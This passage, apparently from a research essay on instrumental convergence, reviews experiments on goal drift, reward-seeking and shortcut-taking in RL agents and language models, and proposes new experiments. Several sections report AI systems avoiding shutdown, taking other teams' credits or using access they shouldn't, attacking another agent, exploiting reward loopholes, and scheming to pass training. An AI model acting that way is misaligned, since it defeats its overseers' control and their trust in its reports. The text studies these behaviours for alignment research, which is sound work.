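This doesn't show that useful subgoals are harder to remove than other proxies. In the same researchers' maze with cheese in the corner, the proxy was just a location, yet ordinary training also needed about 10 per cent of levels to be revealing. When the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

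### Why this does not test the full argument

The keys experiment shares most features with the locked corridor. The agent needed keys to earn any reward, never had a useless key in training, and stayed competent when the supply of keys changed. Ngo and colleagues use it as their example of goal misgeneralization. The experiment supports the idea that an agent trained on a correct reward can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, at least in its behaviour.

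The agent's only goal was to open chests. Both teams varied the numbers of keys and chests, but neither trained an agent on several goals for comparison. We therefore can't tell from their results whether goal randomization would have increased surplus gathering, reduced it or had no effect. Training on more goals that all need keys might reinforce key-gathering more broadly, but it might also teach the agent to check what its current goal requires, which could help it notice when it has enough keys.

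### Language models with a temporary goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave a language model in a simulated stock-trading firm an instrumental goal in words, explained its purpose, and said when to drop it. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent one.

In this experiment, the agent's lasting goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Its instructions were to maximise profits first, as a step towards that goal, until a condition such as a target fund size was met. The condition was met at a preset time, whatever the agent bought. The agent then had ten trading quarters to notice the change and return to minimising emissions.

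The researchers scored two kinds of failure from 0 to 1. The score for purchases compared the agent's spending on low-emission shares with its spending in a run that had no profit phase. An agent that spent 60 per cent of its budget on them instead of 80 per cent scored 0.2. The other score measured how many of the profit-phase shares the agent still held at the end, despite instructions to sell shares with high emissions.

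They tested four models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no measurable error in its purchases in 240 runs, including some with profit phases of 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also drifted, and the drift tended to grow as the profit phase got longer.

All the models were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost exactly what it should have, but it kept more of its old shares after longer profit phases. In the keycard comparison, keeping old shares is like a robot failing to put down its old card. Only continued buying resembles gathering surplus cards, as a robot does when it goes to fetch another.

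Further tests suggested why the models drifted. The researchers first replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or part of a word). Drift was usually much lower, so length alone couldn't explain it. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own earlier replies with random strings. The more of these strings the models had seen, the more they failed at the task afterwards. A model that produces random strings because its earlier replies contained them presumably doesn't value those strings for their own sake. Arike and colleagues conclude that copying earlier behaviour is the main cause of the drift, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

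If they are right, a model that keeps buying profitable shares may just be continuing a pattern. The profit goal also came from the prompt and lasted for one conversation, during which the model's weights didn't change. The researchers say they didn't investigate goals acquired in training, which are the goals that matter for convergent final goals.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the goals, making emissions cuts the temporary goal and profit the lasting one. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch back. Most then drifted little, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more trouble acting on the goal they had identified.

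The researchers also had GPT-4o mini play the first part of the simulation, including ten quarters after the switch, before a newer model took over. When the temporary goal had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten more quarters. The other models put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the inherited environmental ones. They recognized the goal but only partly acted on it, which looks more like incomplete follow-through than a desire for environmental shares.

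Unclear instructions can produce similar results. Menon and colleagues ran a related test in which a newer model took over from GPT-4o mini. They compared prompts with and without an explicit requirement that the agent use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only with the explicit prompt, while most other models improved slightly or not at all.

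### When nobody suggests the subgoal

To learn about goals that come from training, researchers need tests in which the prompt doesn't supply the subgoal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) has seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt doesn't mention. In one, an agent has to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the services down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team. Other shortcuts let the agent keep its machine running, disable shutdown controls or leave hidden notes for future sessions.

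Two of the eight versions of each task closely resemble propping open the doors in the corridor. The rules permit the shortcut in both versions, but it helps with the task in only one. Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it wasn't.

An agent that valued credits or continued operation for its own sake would have had a reason to take the shortcut in both versions. The drop from 17 to 1 suggests that agents mostly took shortcuts as a means to complete their tasks. The other results fit this reading. When the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 if the researchers had blocked it. The researchers also reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure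 first.

This evidence is limited because agents rarely took the shortcut even when it was permitted and useful, so their use of it had little room to fall. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the whole study, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. A weak final goal might also go unnoticed in short tasks where the agent is busy with something else. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that they recorded the agents' actions, not their underlying goals.

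*SysAdmin* (2026) also found low rates, with models showing power-seeking behaviour in 1.82 per cent of tasks on average and resource acquisition in 0.87 per cent. The researchers tested their method by explicitly telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the method readily detected the behaviour. But a count of resource acquisition doesn't distinguish agents that take only what their task needs from agents that take more, so we can't infer an agent's final goal from the count alone.

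High rates can be just as hard to interpret, because they may depend on wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models avoided being shut down while working on a task. Grok 4 avoided shutdown 67 per cent of the time when told to allow it even if this interrupted its work. When the instructions added that this took priority over any other instruction, the rate was 2 per cent. The drop suggests that much of the behaviour came from putting the task ahead of the shutdown instruction. It doesn't rule out a final goal of staying on, because a model with that goal might still obey a sufficiently forceful order.

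*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulated world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials under the default prompt, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These figures would fit attacks in five of six trials and one of six, so the true rates are very uncertain. Energy was also still useful to the agents, so the attacks can't show whether the agents would have gathered more than they needed.

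### Following one model through training

None of these tests shows whether training strengthened the behaviour. He et al. (2025) studied the closely related question of whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, using InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same scenarios to test 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different stages of its training.

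The model first learned from example answers and then from comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage of training used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outputs a program could check, such as mathematics and coding problems. GPT-4o judged whether the model's response to each scenario expressed instrumental reasoning, such as reasoning about evading shutdown or copying itself.

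| Version of the model | Scenarios with an instrumental response (of 76) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning on many different problems didn't steadily increase instrumental responses. Their share rose early, then fell to less than half of what it had been before training on comparisons. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 per cent after training on example answers to 22.4 per cent in the final version. The researchers didn't test the versions in between, so an early rise could have gone unnoticed.

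This is evidence against a simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always brings more instrumental behaviour. It is weaker evidence about universally useful subgoals, because probably few of the training problems required them, even though the problems had many different goals. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, getting a mathematics or coding answer right gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself.

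The benchmark also measures what a model writes, often in reply to a leading question. In one scenario, the model is asked how it would handle sceptics at a climate conference and invited to include steps that people might not immediately notice. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on 69 per cent of responses on average, but only 55 per cent at step 200, where the share peaked. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response might also have affected the results. If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, it would have cut off more of their answers before they reached a plan.

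### The experiment that would test the argument directly

A search of arXiv found no experiment that trains matched agents on one, several and many goals and then measures surplus gathering. Such an experiment wouldn't need a large model. It could use a simple grid building with 16 rooms, each containing an object that can serve as the goal. Some agents would train with 1 possible goal, some with 4 and some with all 16. The agents would otherwise be identical, and even those with a single goal would receive it as part of their input.

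A locked gate would separate the starting point from all the rooms, and a blue card would open it. A red card would open a second gate, which would block the way to half of the rooms. The blue card would therefore be useful under every goal, while the red card, the control, would be useful under only some. Neither card would earn a reward. The experimenters should swap the colours in half of the training runs, because agents can prefer a colour for reasons unrelated to its use.

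An agent with one goal will probably become skilled sooner than an agent with several. If both train for the same number of steps, the first will therefore spend more of its training fetching cards and being rewarded afterwards. As the ten-location example showed, skill alone can strengthen the link between a key and reward. The experimenters should therefore save copies of each agent throughout training and compare the agents twice, once at an equal number of steps and once at an equal success rate. If all the agents keep training until every group succeeds in, say, 95 per cent of episodes, the final agents will match in both steps and success rate, but those that became skilled sooner will have had more practice since.

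After training, the experimenters would open both gates, leave cards off the direct route, and see whether the agents still fetch them. An agent that had never seen an open gate might fetch a card only because it didn't realise it could walk through. Practice with open gates would fix this, but if cards were present, it would also teach the agent that cards are sometimes useless. One solution is to open the gates during training only in episodes with no cards in the building. The agents would then learn to use open gates without learning whether a card is worth fetching when the gates are open. A second test would keep the gates locked, give the agent the cards it needs, and see whether it collects more.

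Agents sometimes walk over a card by accident, so the experimenters would need to subtract how often agents cross the same spot when the card is invisible. They could also place cards at different distances to find out how much reward an agent will give up for one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an 8-step detour reduces the discounted reward for reaching the goal by 7.7 per cent. If an agent makes that detour half the time, it behaves roughly as though the card were worth that much. Small values would be worth detecting because, in the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, even a slight confusion of means with ends in a learned reward function leads to severe misalignment.

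If goal randomization strengthens universally useful proxies, agents trained on more goals should collect more surplus blue cards, and the difference between the numbers of surplus blue and red cards they collect should widen. If they collect about as many surplus blue cards as single-goal agents but fewer red ones, the proxy persists under randomization but doesn't get stronger. If they collect more of both, training on many goals may make agents more inclined to pick things up in general. If they collect fewer of both, training on many goals has probably taught them to check what they need.

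A blue card helps in every locked episode, but a red card helps in only about half of them when the goals are evenly mixed. Agents might therefore prefer blue cards because they help more often, not because they help under every goal. Adding a green card could separate these explanations. It would open a third gate that blocks the way in a random half of the episodes, whatever the goal. If agents treat surplus green cards like red ones, their preference depends on how often a card is useful. If they treat them more like blue ones, it depends on whether the card is useful under every goal.

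Finally, the experimenters could continue training with the gates open and cards present. If the agent's interest in cards fades quickly, the cards were probably a secondary reward left over from the locked building. If it persists even though the detours keep reducing the agent's reward, that would be stronger evidence that training had made the card a final goal.

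## Why expect this proxy rather than the stated goal or reward itself?

The proposed experiment compares two kinds of card, but an agent trained on many goals could also learn to pursue whatever goal it is given, or to pursue a high score. Both correlate with reward under every goal. An agent that learned to pursue either one would fetch a keycard only when it needed it.

### Following the stated goal

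Kokotajlo raises an objection that applies to any proxy. The goals that developers intend, or write down for the system, usually earn high reward in training too, so why wouldn't the system learn those instead?

If the reward is correct, pursuing the stated goal earns it more reliably than pursuing any subgoal. In the ten-location example, standing at the right door isn't enough to earn reward, but a robot that sets out to deliver a parcel to door 3 will fetch the card on the way. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris put this in causal terms by asking which motives would lead an AI to act in ways that make training strengthen those motives. Gathering resources can help cause reward in a coding task, but an AI also needs some other motive that leads it to finish the task.

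Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish a simple drive to stockpile from a desire for long-term power, which an AI can satisfy only after training, when people rely on it for real work. An AI that wants long-term power has a reason to score well on every training task, because otherwise its developers might retrain it or never release it. They call such an AI a schemer. A desire for long-term power could therefore produce top scores by itself, while a simple drive to stockpile could not. Ngo's convergent final goals include both, and value systematization is one way a drive to stockpile might grow into a desire for long-term power.

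When the reward is wrong, training can favor another goal over the stated one. If some of the tests that score a program contain errors, an AI that aims to pass the tests will outscore one that aims to write the program its developers wanted. Kokotajlo describes a less obvious case where the written rules include "Always be honest" but a looser idea of honesty helps the AI finish tasks and please its raters. Training could then change what the AI takes "honest" to mean while leaving the rule in place.

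The stated goal is easy for a network to find because it is part of the input, although a network trained from scratch must first learn to read it. An agent that has learned to follow the goal should do well in new settings. For example, it would ignore cards when the doors are open, and it could accept a new destination. The main risk is that it has learned to interpret the stated goal as a slightly different one.

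### Getting a high score

An agent that aims at reward itself never loses reward in training by pursuing the wrong thing, even when the scoring is faulty, as long as it correctly judges what will score well. Kokotajlo gives this as the main argument for expecting reward-seeking. An agent with any other aim will sometimes give up some reward, and training will then push it towards seeking reward.

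Kokotajlo also lists several replies. Such conflicts might never come up in training, or might be too rare to matter over a finite number of training steps. Some proxy might predict reward just as well and be easier to learn. Most people also aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour, though drug addicts nearly are.

Good behaviour in training can't show whether an agent has learned a proxy, the stated goal or the reward itself, as we saw with the bonus for keys. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is trained on labels that are always correct and might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give.

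*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two in language models. The researchers trained two copies of a model on large sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model in training, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers included both parties, with opposing preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might assume that everyone else wants it too.

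Both copies then received a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
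| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some sets than others. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

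This is better evidence for reward-seeking than anyone has for convergent final goals in language models. But the study compares earlier and later stages of one training run rather than narrower and wider sets of tasks, so it doesn't show that variety caused the change. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer, which would side with the grader to protect some other goal.

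It is hard to predict what a reward-seeker would do when nobody is scoring it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that it might act as though training were still going on. The paper also describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its reward inside a sealed-off environment. If it believes the offer, an AI that wants reward in the current episode should set the reward to the maximum. A robot that wants keycards has no particular reason to do so. An AI that mainly wants its developers to keep using it would probably decline, since accepting would give it away.

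### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

Universally useful subgoals are supposed to outlast other proxies because they help with every task. By the same reasoning, diversifying training goals should favour reward-seeking at least as much. Every training task has a score, but many tasks, such as mathematics problems, give an agent little reason to gather resources.

*Physics of RL* turns this into a simple mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Average reward on task i is then

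Rᵢ = pᵢaᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)bᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, aᵢ is the average reward on those attempts, and bᵢ is the average reward on the rest. The post calls bᵢ the "local skill", because it comes from habits that suit one task and may not help with others.

Suppose that at first the model reasons about reward in one attempt out of 1,000 (p = 0.001), and that doing so raises its average reward from b = 0.4 to a = 0.6. Let one parameter set the log-odds of p and another the log-odds of b. The slope of average reward is p(1 − p)(a − b), or about 0.0002, for the first parameter, and (1 − p)b(1 − b), or about 0.24, for the second. On a single task, the task-specific skill that sets b therefore improves about 1,200 times faster at first than the tendency to reason about reward. The model will probably master the task before it forms a habit of thinking about reward.

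Now suppose there are 10,000 such tasks. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully from each task to all the others, the combined push towards it is 10,000 times as strong, or about 2. If local skills don't carry over at all, the push on each one is still 0.24, so the habit now grows faster. The post's simulations follow this pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to win.

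This result depends heavily on what carries over between tasks. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, and it treats everything other than reasoning about reward as local. But following instructions is also useful in nearly every task, and improvement in one task should carry over to others. One reader made a similar point about arithmetic, which also generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking. A footnote says that much of the discussion would apply to power-seeking if it helped in enough of the training tasks. The post's model therefore supports the idea that variety favours motives and skills that carry over between tasks, but it doesn't show which of them would dominate.

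Mallen and Shlegeris reach a similar conclusion without the equations. When an AI meets an unfamiliar training task, it may have no specific habit that helps but still know what would score well. Training then strengthens the general motive that led it to act on this knowledge. They add that this may not happen if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, such as test cases and a model that rates answers, because one narrow motive for each kind could then earn full reward, however many tasks there are.

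Ngo doubted that training could easily instil a desire for a high score, both because reward tampering is hard to discover by accident and because of a comparison with evolution. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* weakens the first reason. Researchers trained language models in four games with deliberate loopholes, one of which involved reward tampering, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes. The study only shows how models behave when a loophole is within reach, so it doesn't establish whether they want a high score.

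The comparison with evolution also seems weaker for language models than for simpler agents. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a desire, whereas a language model can learn about graders and reward before it receives any reward. Ngo's doubt is more convincing for an agent in a small maze, which has no obvious way to represent the process that scores it.

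### Other proxies

Resources have a clear advantage over an on-screen score as a proxy, because most office work has no such score. The score is easy to represent, though, and it predicts reward very well in the games that Kokotajlo's imagined system plays.

Kokotajlo's second objection is that convergent goals are a rather specific class compared with all the other possible proxies. Randomizing the goal removes many of these others, but not all. For instance, a habit of making work look finished could earn reward in almost any task where the grader can't check everything. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current systems have a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, along with various narrower bad habits. The same post says that AIs working on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys they shouldn't or cross security boundaries.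 It describes this as something they do to succeed at the task, so what may look like a desire for access would be only an instrumental goal, as it seems to have been for most of the agents that took shortcuts in the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

The number of possible proxies doesn't determine how likely each one is, because networks learn some goals much more easily than others. In the maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, an agent could have learned to get cheese in that corner and avoid it everywhere else. This would have earned full reward, but nobody would have predicted it. Kokotajlo says guessing which goals a network will learn easily is still more an art than a science. The objection is therefore a reason to be less confident in convergent goals, but it's hard to say how much less.

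Developers' tests could favour convergent goals. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that companies examine a model's behaviour before release and change the training if they dislike what they find. An assistant that stops work to watch a score counter is easy to notice, and a careful test might expose a reward-seeker. A robot that delivers every parcel and also likes keycards could pass both kinds of check, unless a tester offered it keycards it didn't need.

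### Three forecasters' estimates

Kokotajlo and colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely a given kind of goal was to feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, the imagined system in their scenario.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
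| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The outcomes can overlap, so each column adds up to at least 250 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of proxies doesn't leave only 20 per cent for everything else. The forecast also puts convergent goals and all other proxies in one row. Someone could have given that row a high probability because they were confident about score counters, even if they doubted that an AI would ever want resources for their own sake.

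These figures are three people's opinions about an imaginary system. All three worked on the same scenario, yet their estimates for reward range from 5 to 50 per cent. The figures date from April 2025, more than a year before Højmark and colleagues published their o3 results.

### What pretraining changes

A maze agent has learned nothing about instructions when its training starts. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge amount of human text, then usually train it to follow instructions before the most intensive reinforcement learning starts. By that point it can read the goal, and it has learned what keycards are for and some of what people mean when they ask for something.

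This gives the stated goal a head start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, notes that what a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first, which it calls a rich-get-richer effect. If a model nearly always begins by trying to do what the user asked, most of its rewards will strengthen that approach. But pretraining can also help the keycard, because in the ten-location example the card's link to reward was weak only while the agent was still bad at reaching the stated goal.

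*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that concepts an AI learns early, such as honesty and helpfulness, are more likely to shape its motives. The essay acknowledges the standard reply that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. Kokotajlo makes the same point by observing that people often know what their parents or bosses want but do something else, or go along with it only to get good grades.

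Pretraining also teaches a model about money, power and cheating. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary result in which training a model on documents about reward hacking, meaning getting reward in ways the developers didn't intend, made the model do more of it. Pretraining therefore makes all the rival goals easier to represent. The stated goal has an extra advantage because the model has practice acting on instructions.

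Kokotajlo suggests how reinforcement learning could later erode this advantage. In his scenario, a model trained to be a helpful assistant discovers that long tasks go better if it collects information, builds up resources and flatters people. At first it reasons each time that doing so will help it be helpful. This reasoning takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves the habits, which have become final goals. However, an agent that plans well may not need such habits, as the economists' model of evolved desires suggested.

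The same process could produce reward-seeking instead. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an AI that seeks reward only to gain power later. If it only ever has to get reward in training, the rest of its plan goes unused and may weaken, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake. So even if training turns means into ends, the end could be reward, which a schemer pursues as a means on every task, including those that need no resources.

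Pretraining still seems to have a strong influence. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. They expect pretraining's influence to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. The growing gap in the o3 results fits that expectation, at least for reward-seeking.

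### More than one goal at once

An agent could have several of these goals at once, such as following its instructions and also being drawn to resources. Kokotajlo describes two ways of combining goals. In a weighted compromise, the agent always cares about both goals and trades one off against the other, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and the other in the rest. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave weighted compromises probabilities of 40, 90 and 80 per cent, and if-else compromises 80, 90 and 80 per cent. These figures cover mixtures of any of the goals in the table.

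Even a weak attraction can decide what an agent does when it has nothing left to do for its main goal. Suppose a robot values a delivery at 1 and each keycard at 0.05, and discounts the delivery by 1 per cent for every step it takes. If the right door is 10 steps away, the delivery is worth about 0.90. A 5-step detour for a spare card lowers that value by 0.044, so the robot makes the detour. A 6-step detour lowers it by 0.053, so it doesn't. In a busy building with few cards nearby, the robot would look like one that cares only about parcels. But once it has delivered its last parcel, a detour no longer delays a delivery, and the robot will cross the whole building for a card.

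An if-else compromise could be harder to detect. Kokotajlo imagines a system with a strong habit of keeping its options open, which it regards as a way to serve its official goals. The system drops the habit when it obviously conflicts with those goals and follows it otherwise. Many companies with a charitable mission behave like this, choosing whatever is most profitable unless it plainly contradicts the mission. A developer who tested such a system with clear conflicts would see it follow its official goals every time. The habit would show only in cases where the official goals left room for argument.

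Mixtures like these might not last. Kokotajlo notes that an agent with different goals in different circumstances can often serve them all better by changing itself to pursue a weighted combination of them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the original account left out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on what AIs want. If so, the mixture that training produces would be only a starting point.

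The danger also depends on how much it takes to satisfy the extra desire. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an unintended preference that takes little to satisfy isn't inherently dangerous, and compares it to human hunger. The risk arises when the AI's best way to satisfy the preference is to get around its developers' control. If a robot likes to have a keycard with it, its owners can let it keep one, but that won't satisfy a robot that always wants another.

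## Can training be varied so that the subgoal stops predicting reward?

Randomizing a robot's destination doesn't keep it from learning to always seek another keycard, because a keycard opens the door to every destination. But designers can also vary whether the card is useful, by leaving some doors unlocked or putting out more cards than the robot can use. This approach can work, since Shah and colleagues' agents stopped gathering useless shields once their training episodes included stretches without monsters. How well it works depends on how much reward the agent loses by gathering things it doesn't need.

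### What a surplus key costs

Ordinary training already slightly discourages gathering surplus keys, because a trip to fetch a useless key delays the reward. Suppose the trip takes five extra steps and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. The delay then reduces the discounted reward by 4.9 per cent (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). If surplus keys appear in 2 per cent of episodes, an agent that always fetches them loses only about 0.1 per cent of its average reward.

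Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels penalised an agent that only ran right about nine times as much as surplus keys in 2 per cent of episodes would penalise an agent that collected them, because an agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward. Surplus keys would have to appear in about 18 per cent of episodes to match that penalty. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. both used a discount factor of 0.999 in their versions of the keys-and-chests game. At that discount factor, a five-step detour reduces the reward by 0.5 per cent, so even surplus keys in every episode wouldn't match the CoinRun penalty unless the detours were longer.

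Longer training can partly make up for a weak signal. In the maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated the two in 0.1 per cent of levels. When they trained the agent for more than 200 million steps, it gradually stopped favouring the dish. When even fewer levels separated the cheese from the dish, training for up to 1.5 billion steps brought diminishing returns.

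Designers can also strengthen the signal. If surplus keys appear in half of all episodes, the average loss rises to about 2.5 per cent. If they still appear in 2 per cent of episodes but each one reduces the agent's reward by an extra 0.5, the loss is about 1.1 per cent.

The placement of surplus keys also matters. An agent only weakly attracted to keys skips the distant ones, so if every surplus key in training is at least five steps out of the way, training may do nothing to weaken that attraction. Designers would therefore need to put surplus keys at many distances, including very short ones.

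Training would also need to let episodes continue after the agent finishes its task. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game, the episode ends once the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow, so training never penalises the agent for what it would do afterwards.

### Tasks that need no key

In the ten-location building, the skilled agent gets a key in 70 per cent of episodes and reaches the stated goal in 90 per cent. Suppose the doors are now unlocked in half of the tasks. The agent earns the reward in 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.765 of episodes, and it has both the key and the reward in 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The key's correlation with reward is therefore

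φ = (0.63 − 0.7 × 0.765) / √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.765 × 0.235) = 0.0945 / 0.194 = 0.49,

compared with 0.85 when every task needs a key. The same calculation works for other mixtures.

| Share of tasks that need no key | Key's correlation with reward | Average reward gained by having a key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

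Adding tasks that need no key weakens the correlation but doesn't reverse it. Even when 90 per cent of tasks need no key, an agent that couldn't tell which tasks those were would do best to fetch one whenever the trip reduced its reward by less than 0.09. In an even mixture, an unneeded key would have to reduce reward by 0.9, the skilled agent's expected reward for the whole task, to cancel the average advantage of having one.

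Designers don't need to go that far if the agent can see whether the doors are locked. The overall correlation of 0.49 combines 0.85 in the locked tasks with 0 in the unlocked tasks, and the agent can learn to treat the two kinds of task differently.

### Fetching the key only when it helps

The aim is conditional pursuit, in which the agent fetches a key only when it needs one. Suppose half of the tasks need a key, fetching one always takes five steps, and the agent never goes to the wrong door. Ignoring the discount for the rest of the journey, an agent that never fetches a key gets an average reward of 0.5. An agent that always fetches one gets 0.951, and an agent that fetches one only when necessary gets 0.976. Learning to fetch keys raises the average reward by about 0.45, while learning to check whether a key is needed adds only another 0.025. The agent may well learn to fetch a key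 every time long before it learns to check.

An agent that earns the full 0.976 may still have learned a general desire for keys with narrow exceptions, a possibility Ngo and colleagues raise. Designers can make this less likely by making the key useless in several unrelated ways during training. The door might be open, the lock might be broken, a colleague might let the robot in, or the robot might already have a key. Designers could hold one of these cases out of training as a test. A robot that has learned what keys are for should ignore the key in the new case too, but one that has learned a list of exceptions probably won't.

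### Searching for revealing cases

Designers may not know which cases to add. Minimax-regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested against ordinary random sampling of levels, searches for them automatically. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is how far it falls short of the best possible score there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected discounted reward. One part of the training program looks for levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it sees more of those levels.

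In theory, it doesn't matter how rare such levels were to begin with. If the agent can see which level it is on, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture of those levels, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

Choosing the levels with the lowest scores doesn't work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the maze with cheese in the corner, usually about 80 per cent of the selected levels were impossible to solve, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. No agent could have scored anything on those levels, so the agent learned nothing from them and their regret was zero. Selecting levels with high regret therefore avoids them.

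The regret-based programs stored 4,096 levels at a time and replaced them as they found others with higher regret. The more advanced program, ACCEL, also made small random edits to stored levels. The programs estimated regret by comparing the agent's current score on a level with its best previous score there. The researchers also tried calculating the best possible score exactly.

In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods taught agents to find the cheese elsewhere when just 1 per cent of the original levels had it away from the corner. Ordinary random sampling needed about 10 per cent. With exact regret, ACCEL worked in all three of the researchers' games at every non-zero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

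The game with keys and chests was harder, and ACCEL did worse there than random sampling when it used estimated regret. An agent that gathers too many keys rarely gets a high score by chance on a level with few chests, so its best past score underestimates what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low, and ACCEL selects other levels more often. Calculating the regret exactly meant comparing 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect keys and open chests on each level. That is feasible on a small grid, but there is no comparable calculation for most office work.

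The method also needs a way to produce the revealing levels. When the original training set contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. In the keys game, the edits randomly made either keys or chests scarce, which means the researchers had already thought of making keys plentiful.

One of the two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state is that designers can train the agent on revealing levels once they have identified them. If the program can generate only buildings with locked doors and no spare keys, an agent that likes keys for their own sake may have no regret in any of them. The guarantee then doesn't cover unlocked buildings.

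The second assumption is that the reward reliably favours the intended goal on revealing levels. The researchers acknowledge that real reward rules may fail in unusual cases. For example, when the subgoal is acquiring resources, someone rating a finished project may not notice that the agent also opened three accounts it didn't need, or may even be impressed by its thoroughness.

The guarantee also allows bad habits that lose little reward. An agent that always makes a five-step detour for a useless key has a regret of 0.049, so it satisfies the guarantee if ε is 0.05. The search would probably concentrate first on levels where the agent fails completely, because their regret is much higher. Minimax-regret training is therefore better suited to removing a proxy that makes the agent fail than one that slows it slightly.

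### Training language models to use only what they need

A language model's equivalent of a surplus key might be an unnecessary web search or access to more files than the task requires. Rewarding only the answer does little to discourage this, so Yang and colleagues penalised unnecessary searches in their experiment with misleading tags.

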